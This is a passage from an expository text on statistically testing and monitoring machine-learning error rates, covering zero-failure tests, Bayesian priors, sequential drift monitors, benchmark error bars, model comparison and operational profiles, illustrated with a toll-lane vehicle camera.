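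Adding a photograph to such a set can only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged. A tester who nests small sets inside larger ones therefore knows in advance that the larger test is at least as strict for every program. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compared two neural networks, OR-CNN and CORAL-CNN, this way. They used age estimates from three trained versions of each network, which the developers of one of the networks had published for a database of real photographs. With 60 minors in the set, OR-CNN looked better, letting through 51–59% of adults against 40–47% for CORAL-CNN. With 1,550 minors the order reversed, to 5–21% for OR-CNN against 25–35% for CORAL-CNN. OR-CNN apparently made rare but large overestimates, which were unlikely to appear in a small set.

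If the minors are sampled at random, the guarantee still holds when the threshold is set after the test, even though every program then passes. Let *p* be the share of minors the shop will tolerate letting through, and consider the age estimate that exactly this share of all minors exceed. The chosen threshold is too low only if all *N* minors in the sample have estimates below that value, which has probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same expression as before. The guarantee fails if the sample is not random, and Ivrissimtzis and colleagues recommend a carefully selected one. They warn that setting the threshold after the test could make the reliability estimate too optimistic, and they treat the formula as a rule of thumb.

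The usual objection to zero-failure tests is that a single outlier can decide the result. In the simulation, one outlier made the threshold for 600 photographs higher than the one for 1,500. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues reply that allowing a few failures confuses accepting some errors on minors, so that fewer adults are checked, with making allowance for bad photographs in the test set. A tester who allows no failures has to examine each outlier to find out whether it is a real error or a bad photograph.

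They give an example in which people, not software, estimated the ages of 215 children and teenagers. One person was recorded as six years old but had an average estimate of 42.8. The record was plainly wrong, and including it would have raised the threshold from 29 to 43. They would also remove a grainy photograph that showed only half a face, unless the shop's cameras produce such images. Photographs of teenagers with sunglasses or heavy make-up should stay, perhaps in a separate, stricter set, because teenagers will try this in shops.

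I think this is a good argument for inspecting outliers, but the inspector should set her rules for excluding photographs before the test and apply them to the whole set. If she examines only the cases that the system got wrong, she will remove the labelling mistakes that count against the system and leave the ones that count in its favour.

### Rates too low to test

For small rates, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, and −ln 0.05 is close to 3. To show a rate below *r* with 95% confidence, a tester therefore needs about 3/*r* cases without an error. For a rate of one in a million, the tester needs about three million photographs. A computer can process them quickly, but a clerk also has to supply the reference answers, which would take more than 4,000 hours at five seconds each.

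Aviation requires far lower rates, commonly less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours for critical aircraft computers. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this limit is not absurdly strict. If a system just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft contains many such systems.

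Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such software. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, the average time to a single failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once shortens this to 114 years. Faster testing helps only if the system handles few inputs in use. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing one copy would take 16 days. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can skip very little idle time.

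Repairing faults as they appear has diminishing returns. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini report from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the ones that remain rarely cause any. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

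Another proposal is to run several independently written programs and let them vote. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in a million, two of them fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and failures coincided far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for any version to handle. In the toll lane, heavy spray would probably make a second camera fail along with the first. To prove that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to observe the joint system for as long as they would a single one.

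Standards have not resolved the difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level. The standard also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Adding what was known before the test

The tests so far use only the counted errors. A Bayesian assessor also uses earlier evidence. She expresses her belief about the error rate as a probability distribution, the *prior*, and updates it with the test result to get the *posterior*. She can then state the probability that the camera complies, which a p-value does not give.

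If she treats every error rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely beforehand, 12 errors in 200 give a 21% probability that the rate is at most 5%. If she has good experience with the supplier and chooses a prior equivalent to three errors in 100 earlier photographs, the probability rises to 53%. Because the prior changes the result this much, she has to justify the experience she bases it on.

For very low rates, nearly everything depends on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. With a prior that represents a kind of complete ignorance, the probability that it runs for another period *t* without failing is:

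*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

For *t* = *t*₀ this probability is one half, so a thousand faultless hours give an even chance of surviving another thousand. Showing an even chance of surviving a billion hours this way would take a billion hours of faultless testing, which is impractical. An assessor who wants to conclude after only a thousand hours of testing that the system has an even chance of surviving a million must have believed nearly that before testing began. A good record for the development method doesn't justify such a belief either. If the method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects and the assessor began in ignorance, her expected probability of success in the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes.

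An assessor may also choose a prior that implies more than she knows. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only what she can defend, for example "I am 80% confident that the error rate is at most 0.1%". Infinitely many priors are consistent with this statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst prior puts all its probability on two error rates, one low and one high.

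Their formula can be applied to the supplier who wants to show a rate below 1%. If the test has no errors, the worst prior puts 80% on a rate of 0.1% and 20% on a rate just above 1%. The assessor reaches 95% confidence when:

0.8 · 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 · 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 · 0.99ⁿ) ≥ 0.95

This takes 173 vehicles without an error, against 299 in the classical test. If she began with only 50% confidence, she would need 326, so weak prior evidence does not shorten the test here. The two methods are also only loosely comparable, because only the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this particular camera.

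Under this method too, a single error means the test needs many more vehicles. Suppose the assessor also assumes that no camera can have an error rate below 0.01%. If the test produces one error, the least favourable case is that a good camera has exactly that rate, because an error would then be least likely. She now needs 621 vehicles, compared with 173 without an error.

For self-driving cars, prior evidence might come from simulation or from a simple emergency-stop system that engineers can verify by conventional means. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the required test mileage to a feasible amount, but Zhao and colleagues expect some targets to remain infeasible. They mention a possible target of one fatal event in 10 billion miles. Without prior evidence, showing that a car meets this target would take about 30 billion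 faultless miles. When they wrote, Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars, had driven somewhat more than 20 million miles.

Even a cautious prior cannot make up for records that don't distinguish kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a monitor that made four wrong decisions in 50,000, two of them needless interventions and two missed ones. If the log shows only that four failures occurred, an assessor can't tell how many were dangerous. They find that attempts to use such data conservatively can still produce dangerously optimistic claims. A log that separates the two kinds of error is hard to compile, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

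Dependence between tests also makes a perfect record harder to interpret, because an assessor would see the same unbroken run of successes if each test merely repeated the last. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when tests may be correlated, seeing some failures can allow confidence that a system meets a required rate to keep growing towards certainty.

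After a failure, developers usually repair the system and want to restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Bev Littlewood and David Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and assume the repair changed nothing, than to start again. For an ML component, that assumption is not necessarily the worst case. Retraining can change the model's answers on any input, including ones it used to get right, so the old count may no longer describe the new model.

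### Errors that arrive one at a time

A supplier whose camera misreads one of the planned 299 vehicles will be tempted to continue to 473, where one error is allowed. Each plan is valid if the supplier chooses it beforehand. But if the supplier extends the test only after seeing an error, a camera with an error rate of exactly 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets a second chance that neither calculation included.

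Testing a camera repeatedly while it is in service makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the operator with the 5% limit tests 200 new vehicles every month and raises an alarm if it finds 16 or more errors. For a camera exactly at the limit, the probability of a false alarm is 4.4% each month, but the probability of at least one over a year is 42%. If the operator instead keeps one running total and applies the usual 5% test after every vehicle, a false alarm is eventually certain.

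In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show by simulation that checking a test repeatedly raises its false-alarm rate. They computed a standard lower confidence bound for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, accepting a 10% chance of a false alarm, meaning a bound above the true rate. When they computed the bound once, at a sample size fixed in advance, the false-alarm rate stayed within 10%. When they recomputed it as tosses came in, the share of sequences with at least one false alarm quickly rose above 10%. A tester can correct for this by dividing the total allowed chance of a false alarm among the looks, for example by giving look *i* a share of 6/(π²*i*²). With a total of 5%, the first look gets 3% but the tenth gets only 0.03%, so the test loses much of its power.

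Abraham Wald developed a better method in the 1940s, the *sequential probability ratio test*. It compares two error rates, say 5% and 10%, by keeping a running score. Each wrong output adds ln 2 = 0.693 because it is twice as likely at 10%, and each correct output subtracts 0.054 because it is slightly less likely at 10%. If the operator accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the camera and a 5% risk of wrongly accepting it, the test rejects the camera when the score reaches 2.94 and accepts it at −2.94. It can therefore reject the camera after five errors in a row or accept it after 55 correct readings in a row. On average the test needs about 160 vehicles if the true rate is 5% and about 130 if it is 10%. A test with a fixed sample size and the same risks needs about 290.

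Wald's test requires the tester to know the probability of each observation under both hypotheses. She can calculate these probabilities for a camera with a constant error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas want to monitor models whose error rate may drift and whose errors may differ in seriousness, and in that setting the probabilities are unknown. They therefore use bounds that remain valid however often the tester checks the results and whenever she stops.

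Many such bounds are based on a fair bet. The operator starts with one unit of play money and bets that the camera's error rate is above 5%. The money doubles after each wrong output and is multiplied by 0.90/0.95 after each correct one. On average, it stays the same if the error rate is exactly 5% and shrinks if the rate is lower. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of ever reaching 20 units in such a game is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check after every vehicle, raise an alarm at 20 units, and keep the lifetime risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.

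With 12 errors in 200, the money would be down to 0.16 units. The operator would need 19 errors to raise an alarm at that point, compared with 16 in the test that allows only one look. The threshold is higher because the operator can look at any time.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use labelled examples collected before release to compute an upper bound on a model's original error rate. During operation, their monitor keeps updating a lower bound on the model's average error rate so far. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance, so harmless changes in the inputs do not trigger it. They also describe a version with a fixed limit, which would suit the toll operator. In one experiment, they trained a network on clean handwritten digits, tested it on distorted ones, and allowed the error rate to rise by ten percentage points. Only shifting the digits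 sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, though this distortion is perhaps the mildest to a human eye.

Their monitor needs the true labels of at least some live inputs, and labels are expensive. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) let a second model label additional inputs. The method uses the few true labels to estimate the average error in the second model's labels, then subtracts it. The limit on false alarms therefore holds even if the second model is poor, though a poor one helps little.

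In experiments by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs. As images became noisier, the model's average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only true labels did so at about step 800. A method using no true labels raised none. For a language model answering questions, the error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the first two methods raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530. The researchers accepted a total false-alarm risk of 25% unless they stated otherwise. With the customary 5%, the alarms would come later.

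All these monitors track an average over the whole period of use, so a camera that worked well for a year can deteriorate for some time before the average shows it. *Change detection* looks for the point at which performance deteriorates. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one method, which starts a new test at every time step and raises an alarm as soon as any test rejects. Its guarantee is weaker because false alarms will eventually occur. With a level of 5% for each test, the average wait for the first false alarm is at least 20 steps, so the operator has to choose a much smaller level to keep false alarms acceptably rare. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, apply a related method to deployed models and show that it detects larger increases in the error rate sooner on average. A camera whose lens slowly gathers dirt may therefore misread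 many more vehicles before an alarm than one knocked out of position.

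## How does testing a hypothesis differ from measuring predictive accuracy?

A supplier reports that its camera "achieved 96% accuracy in testing", which is above the 95% needed by the toll operator with the 5% limit. But the supplier and the operator may mean different things by "testing". Machine-learning developers keep some labelled examples out of training, run the finished model on them and report the share it gets right, called the *held-out score*. In statistics and quality assurance, a test is a procedure for deciding about a claim that somebody stated before seeing the data.

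If the supplier tested 200 vehicles drawn at random from the lane, a score of 96% means eight wrong outputs. By the binomial calculation above, a camera with a true error rate of exactly 5% would make eight errors or fewer 33% of the time. The 95% upper bound on this camera's error rate is 7.1%. The score of 96% is the best single estimate of the camera's accuracy, but it does not establish that the camera meets the 95% requirement. The same score on 1,350 vehicles, with 54 errors, would have established this, because a camera with a true error rate of 5% would make 54 errors or fewer only 4.9% of the time.

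The score and the hypothesis test can use the same photographs and the same count, but they differ in what the tester commits to beforehand and what she can conclude afterwards.

| | Held-out score | Hypothesis test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often does the model give the reference answer? | Do the data contradict a stated claim about the error rate? |
| Choices made beforehand | the examples and the measure, such as accuracy | also the claim, the significance level and the sample size |
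| Mistakes kept in check | crediting a model for memorising its training examples | rejecting a true claim and, with enough data, missing a breach of a given size |
| Permitted conclusion | an estimate for similar inputs | rejection of the claim, or no verdict |

Riezler and Hagmann (2021), in *Validity, Reliability, and Significance*, call the usual research routine the "train-dev-test paradigm". Researchers fit a model to training data, choose its settings on development data and score it on test data. Riezler and Hagmann complain that this lets researchers focus on raising the score without asking how much it would vary with other data or settings. They also ask about significance, meaning how likely an observed difference between two models is to be due to chance.

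### One decision per vehicle, one decision per camera

The camera also makes a decision about each vehicle. Li and Tong (2020) compare such decisions with hypothesis tests in *Statistical hypothesis testing versus machine-learning binary classification*. A *binary classifier* gives each input one of two labels, and a hypothesis test also ends in one of two answers, so people easily confuse them. The everyday use of the word "test" adds to the confusion. In Li and Tong's terms, a "COVID-19 test" is a classification because it assigns a label to one patient.

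Li and Tong illustrate hypothesis testing with the search for a biomarker. A researcher asks whether a gene's activity in blood differs between COVID-19 patients and uninfected people. She uses blood samples from many people to make one decision about the gene, whereas a doctor choosing which patients to admit to hospital makes one decision per patient. The doctor can learn from earlier patients whose diagnoses are known, but no data set contains the answer to the researcher's question, because it concerns a whole population. Li and Tong therefore warn against declaring a null hypothesis correct or incorrect based on a p-value; the researcher can only decide whether to reject it.

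A statistician can also write down a hypothesis test before anyone has collected data. For a comparison of a gene's average activity in groups of 10 and 12 people at the 5% level, the standard *t* test rejects equality if the *t* statistic is at least 2.086 in either direction. This rule depends only on the group sizes, the significance level and the assumption that the measurements follow normal distributions. A classifier usually needs labelled examples before it has a rule. Its users can then measure its accuracy on further labelled examples, whereas the users of a hypothesis test cannot observe its power in their data.

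Li and Tong then imagine that researchers have measured everyone in the world. If the gene is a biomarker, they will certainly see the difference, so the power of a valid test is 100%. The doctor may still misdiagnose the next patient, because a sick person and a healthy person can have the same symptoms and laboratory results. In the toll lane, an inspector with the results for every vehicle would know the camera's error rate exactly, but the camera would still misread lorries in heavy spray.

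From these differences, Li and Tong derive five checks for an analyst who has to choose a method:

- decide what counts as a case and what counts as a property of a case
- list the decisions to make
- see whether the data contain known answers to them
- count the cases behind each decision
- ask whether the question concerns a population or a single case

A classifier predicts whether a single photograph shows a lorry, and it can learn from labelled photographs. The inspector wants to know whether the error rate over all the traffic is at most 5%, and she uses 200 photographs to reach one verdict. Her photographs are labelled too, but the labels only give the class of each vehicle and don't tell her whether the overall error rate is within the limit.

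Using a hypothesis test where a classifier would suit the task better can waste information. Biologists know some genes that drive cancer and some neutral ones, and they want to sort the rest. The well-known program TUSON treats this as hypothesis testing. It computes a p-value for each gene on each of several mutation patterns, using the values found in neutral genes, then combines the p-values for each gene. Li and Tong object that TUSON makes little use of the known cancer genes and that each test has low power because it rests on a single case. Combining the p-values also assumes they are independent, although the mutation patterns are correlated. Li and Tong recommend a classifier trained on both groups of known genes, and report that theirs made more accurate discoveries than earlier studies.

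The distinction is less firm in *Standing on the Shoulders of Machine Learning* (2021), which treats hypothesis tests as simple binary classifiers whose test statistic and null distribution serve as the classification algorithm. This view is useful when many data sets with known true answers are available, for instance from simulation. Each data set then becomes one case, and a researcher can train and score a test like any other classifier. The toll inspector has one camera and no such collection, so treating her test as a classifier does not tell her whether its result is correct.

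### Explaining and predicting

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman described one culture that assumes a particular random process behind the data and another that treats the process as unknown and looks for whatever predicts well. He thought his fellow statisticians relied far too much on assumed processes. According to *Machine Learning and Radiogenomics*, statisticians check how well a model fits the assumed form, while machine-learning researchers check its raw predictive performance.

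Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) shows why the best explanation need not give the best predictions. For a numerical prediction, the expected squared error has three parts:

expected squared error = irreducible variance + bias² + estimation variance

*Bias* is the error that would remain with unlimited data because the rule has the wrong form. *Estimation variance* is the error that comes from fitting the rule to a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain a phenomenon tries to make the bias small, while someone who wants to predict it minimises the sum of bias and variance. A person predicting may prefer a simplified rule she knows is false, because the true rule has too many quantities to estimate from a small sample.

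Significance is therefore a poor guide to predictive value. With 100,000 photographs, the average brightness of cars and lorries may differ significantly while the two ranges overlap so much that brightness hardly helps to tell them apart. Conversely, a variable that does not differ significantly between classes can be crucial for classifying cases, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*.

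The inspector's test draws on both traditions, because she uses a sample of vehicles to infer the camera's predictive error rate across a population. She has to justify how she chose the sample, but she doesn't need a theory of how the camera produces its outputs.

### Error bars on benchmark scores

Developers of large language models, the models behind chatbots, compare them on *benchmarks*, which are shared sets of questions with reference answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, criticised the habit of printing the highest score in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead. He treats the questions as a random sample from a larger, unseen population of questions. If a model answers a share *s* of *n* questions correctly, the *standard error*, which is the typical distance between the score and the population value, is roughly:

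SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. For the camera that scored 96% on 200 vehicles, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points and the interval runs from 93.3% to 98.7%, so it includes accuracies below the required 95%.

The formula assumes independent questions, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one text. Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences, the *clustered standard error*:

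SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) · Σ (*sᵢ* − *s*)(*sⱼ* − *s*)

Here *sᵢ* is the score on question *i*, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions from the same group. If a model tends to get all the questions on a text right or all of them wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading benchmark, the corrected standard error for Anthropic's models was three times the simple one.

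*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the same effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. When they came from ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and 95% intervals that assumed independence contained the true score only about half the time. A formula from survey research predicts most of the increase. It multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of problems per template and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With ten problems per template and Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for *ρ*, the factor is 7.7, so the 100 problems are about as informative as 13 independent ones.

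Miller's interval is also unreliable on small benchmarks, because it relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the theorem for fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 small sets of results from models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The flaw is clearest when a model answers all 20 questions on a benchmark correctly, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the model is certain to be perfect.

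Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or one that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

[*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. They consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which gave the earlier bounds of 3.5% and 9.5%, wider than necessary. However, their comparison averages over models with every accuracy from 0 to 100%. An inspector who has promised a maximum risk of error for one camera near 95% may reasonably accept the extra width, because the exact method keeps the risk within that maximum at every accuracy.

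Any interval also depends on which accuracy the tester wants to estimate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, on all similar questions. If the camera always gives the same answer to the same photograph, its accuracy on the supplier's 200 photographs is exactly 96%, and only its accuracy on other vehicles is uncertain. NIST's researchers analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks, and NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who wants to use a model on new questions needs the generalized figure.

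Statistical reporting is now formally expected in at least some research. The author checklist in *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a paper on language models and unusual programming languages, calls for error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for the main claims. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

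### Two models on the same inputs

Benchmark users often have no fixed requirement and only want to know which of two models is better. Their null hypothesis is that both models have the same error rate. If both have processed the same inputs, users can apply Quinn McNemar's 1947 test, which uses the inputs that exactly one model gets wrong.

Suppose the operator runs an old and a new camera on the same 200 vehicles. The old one misreads 12 and the new one five. Both misread four of these vehicles, only the old camera misreads eight, and only the new camera misreads one. If the cameras were equally good, each of the nine vehicles that only one of them misreads would be as likely to count against the old camera as against the new, like a toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as eight to one, in either direction, is:

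*p* = 2 · [C(9, 0) + C(9, 1)] / 2⁹ = 20/512 = 3.9%

For larger numbers, testers can use McNemar's approximation, (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the number of inputs that only the first model gets wrong and *c* is the number that only the second gets wrong. At the 5% level, they reject the hypothesis that the models have equal error rates if the result exceeds 3.84. A standard test that treated the results as two separate samples would give a p-value of about 8%, so testers would miss the difference.

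The new camera is significantly better than the old one, but its five errors in 200 are one too many to conclude that it meets the 5% limit. A supplier can therefore advertise a "significant improvement" without having shown that the camera meets the limit in the contract.

Miller extends paired comparison to scores that are not simply right or wrong. The standard error of the difference between models A and B is:

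SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · Corr)

Corr is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same questions. It is usually positive, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and this makes the comparison more precise without extra data. In Miller's invented example, the model "Galleon" beats "Dreadnought" by 2.5 points on one benchmark and loses by 3.1 and 2.7 points on two others. The standard errors of the three differences are 0.7, 2.1 and 1.7 points, so only Galleon's win is significant, although counting wins would favor Dreadnought.

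Miller also gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference *δ*. Leaving aside variation between repeated runs, it is:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² · *ω*² / *δ*²

Here *ω*² is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question, *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. With a plausible *ω*² of 1/9, detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions, far more than many specialised benchmarks contain.

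Ranking many models also requires many comparisons, each of which is another chance of a false alarm. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) re-examined a public ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. After correction for the 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

### Using a test set again

Selecting a model by its test score inflates both the score and the chance of wrongly passing the hypothesis test. Suppose a supplier tries 20 versions of its camera on the same 200 photographs and offers the operator the best one. Every version has a true error rate of 5%, which is the limit, and the versions make mistakes independently. The best version will make 4.7 errors on average, for a score of 97.6%, although its true accuracy is 95%. The compliance test allows at most four errors. A single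 version would pass only 2.6% of the time, but at least one of the 20 would pass 41% of the time. Real versions of one model share many mistakes, so the effect would be smaller.

A hypothesis tester can correct for a known number of attempts. The simplest method, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the significance level by that number. For 20 versions, the level falls from 5% to 0.25%, and a camera may then make at most two errors in 200 to pass. The correction no longer works if the developers study the misread photographs and retrain the model to suit them, because the later versions then depend on the test set. The remedy, for both scores and hypothesis tests, is to choose the version on development data and use the test photographs only once, at the end.

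Public benchmark questions can also end up in a model's training data. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

Reusing a test set does not always do as much damage as the calculation suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images by closely following the original procedure, after researchers had reused the old ones for years. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that had done better on the old images generally also did better on the new ones. The researchers attributed the fall to slightly harder images, not to repeated use of the test set. Even so, anyone with a requirement on the error rate would have relied on a figure that was far too optimistic.

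### Significant but unimportant

With enough vehicles, a test can detect a breach too small for anyone to care about. Suppose the operator checks a million vehicles and finds an error rate of 5.1%. A camera with a true rate of exactly 5% would produce an error rate at least that high in only about two of every million such tests, so the evidence of a breach is very strong. But the excess is one additional wrong charge per thousand vehicles, which the operator may not think is worth a dispute.

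The American Statistical Association warned in 2016 that business and policy decisions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Li and Tong call both the customary threshold of 0.05 and a proposed replacement, 0.005, arbitrary. In the inspector's test of 200 vehicles, the camera fails with 16 errors but gets no verdict with 15, although the two counts are nearly the same evidence.

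These are good reasons not to stop at a p-value, but the operator still has to accept or refuse the camera, so there must be a cutoff. A task force appointed by the association's president concluded in 2021 that researchers should not abandon p-values and significance tests if they apply and interpret them properly.

The operator can allow for trivial breaches by adding a *tolerance margin*. If an excess of half a percentage point is harmless, the operator tests whether the rate is above 5.5% instead of 5%. The operator can also report an interval. For an observed rate of 5.1% on a million vehicles, the 95% interval runs from 5.06% to 5.14%, so the excess over 5% is real but well within the margin.

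The margin should be based on the cost of errors, such as the refunds that each additional tenth of a percentage point would cause. Both sides have to know the margin, like the limit itself, before the count. Once the margin is published, though, the supplier will probably treat 5.5% as the real limit. An interval also doesn't protect against bad data. Bowyer and colleagues point out that an interval and the corresponding test are equivalent and depend on the same assumptions, including independent sampling.

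### Evaluating the model or the whole product

Accuracy scores and hypothesis tests can both be applied to the wrong thing. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a research agenda from the US National Academies, distinguishes *learner-centric* from *application-centric* evaluation. The first examines an individual ML model, and the second examines the integrated system in the environment where people use it. According to the academies, ML researchers usually look only at a model's accuracy on its task, and hardly any methods exist for evaluating whole applications.

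The academies also distinguish three qualities. Reliability is good performance under expected conditions, robustness is good performance when conditions shift somewhat, and resilience is the ability to perform or recover when something unforeseen happens. They find that research has concentrated on the reliability of models and largely ignored resilience. They also say that general performance measures are usually not enough to judge safety, and call for measures tied to particular tasks and operating scenarios. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on NIST's draft guidance, gives some support for this. It draws on preliminary results for 14 language models, which are consistent with field reports of a gap between benchmark scores and performance in deployment.

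Even a carefully planned significance test on the camera's outputs is learner-centric. The camera may exceed its 5% limit while the axle sensor and the clerk correct nearly every mistake. It may also meet the limit and be useless, for example if it classifies each vehicle only after the driver has paid and left. To test the application, the operator has to state a requirement for the whole plaza, such as charging the wrong rate to fewer than one driver in 200. The inspector then samples final charges instead of camera outputs. By the zero-failure formula, 598 randomly chosen charges without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that the plaza meets this requirement.

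## Over which inputs should errors be counted?

Suppose the camera with the 2% limit misreads 200 of 10,000 photographs, which is exactly 2%, so it just meets the limit on this sample. But 100 of the photographs show vehicles at night, and the camera misreads 20 of those. Its error rate is 20% at night and 1.8% on the other 9,900 photographs.

The overall figure of 2% describes traffic in which one vehicle in a hundred passes at night. If the operator moves the camera to a lane where 30% do, and the camera performs in light and dark as before, its error rate becomes:

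0.7 · 1.8% + 0.3 · 20% = 7.3%

The same camera's error rate now exceeds even the other operator's 5% limit. The supplier could also restrict the contract to daylight, where the camera would comply with an error rate of 1.8%. A limit on an error rate is therefore incomplete unless the contract specifies which inputs count and how often each kind occurs.

### The operational profile

Reliability engineers call the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use its *operational profile*. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), which credits the idea to John Musa's work of 1993, argues that assessors should model the profile explicitly because reliability depends on how people use a system. If the inputs fall into classes, and class *i* has the share *φᵢ* of the inputs and the error rate *pᵢ*, the overall error rate is:

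*r* = Σ *φᵢ* · *pᵢ*

The shares depend on the lane, and a test set has its own shares. A tester who simply counts errors uses the test set's shares, even if they differ from the lane's.

A mismatch between the test inputs and those the system meets in use can reverse a verdict. Wiesbrock (2026) shows this in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* with a program that tells dogs from cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and the developer has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. One tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the true accuracy there is 90.7%. A significance test does not help, because if the accuracy were exactly 90% on each tester's mix of animals, either result would have a probability below one in 10,000. One tester would therefore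 confirm the promise and the other would reject it, both with great confidence. Larger test sets with the same mixes would make them more confident still.

Testers may have good reasons to depart from the profile. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) distinguishes *debug testing*, which looks for inputs that cause errors, from *operational testing*, which estimates how often errors will occur in use. An inspector looking for weaknesses can fill her test set with night photographs, as long as she does not report the result as the lane's error rate. But *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) warns that debug testers who ignore the profile may spend their budget on inputs that hardly ever occur.

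If the mix of classes in a test set differs from the mix in use, testers can compute the error rate for each class and weight it by the class's share in use. With this method, both of Wiesbrock's testers would have arrived at 90.7%. The method works only if the test set contains examples of every class that matters in use, and it makes the estimate less precise. When the inspector reweights her 10,000 photographs for the lane with 30% night traffic, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 night photographs. Her estimate is only about as precise as one from 465 photographs taken at random in the new lane.

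The shares may be uncertain. The toll lane's operator can work out the share of night traffic from the time stamps of unlabelled photographs, but nobody records how much spray each vehicle throws up. When a share is uncertain, the inspector can report the range of profiles for which her verdict holds. This camera's estimated error rate stays within the 5% limit as long as no more than about 17% of vehicles pass at night.

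### An ontology with probabilities

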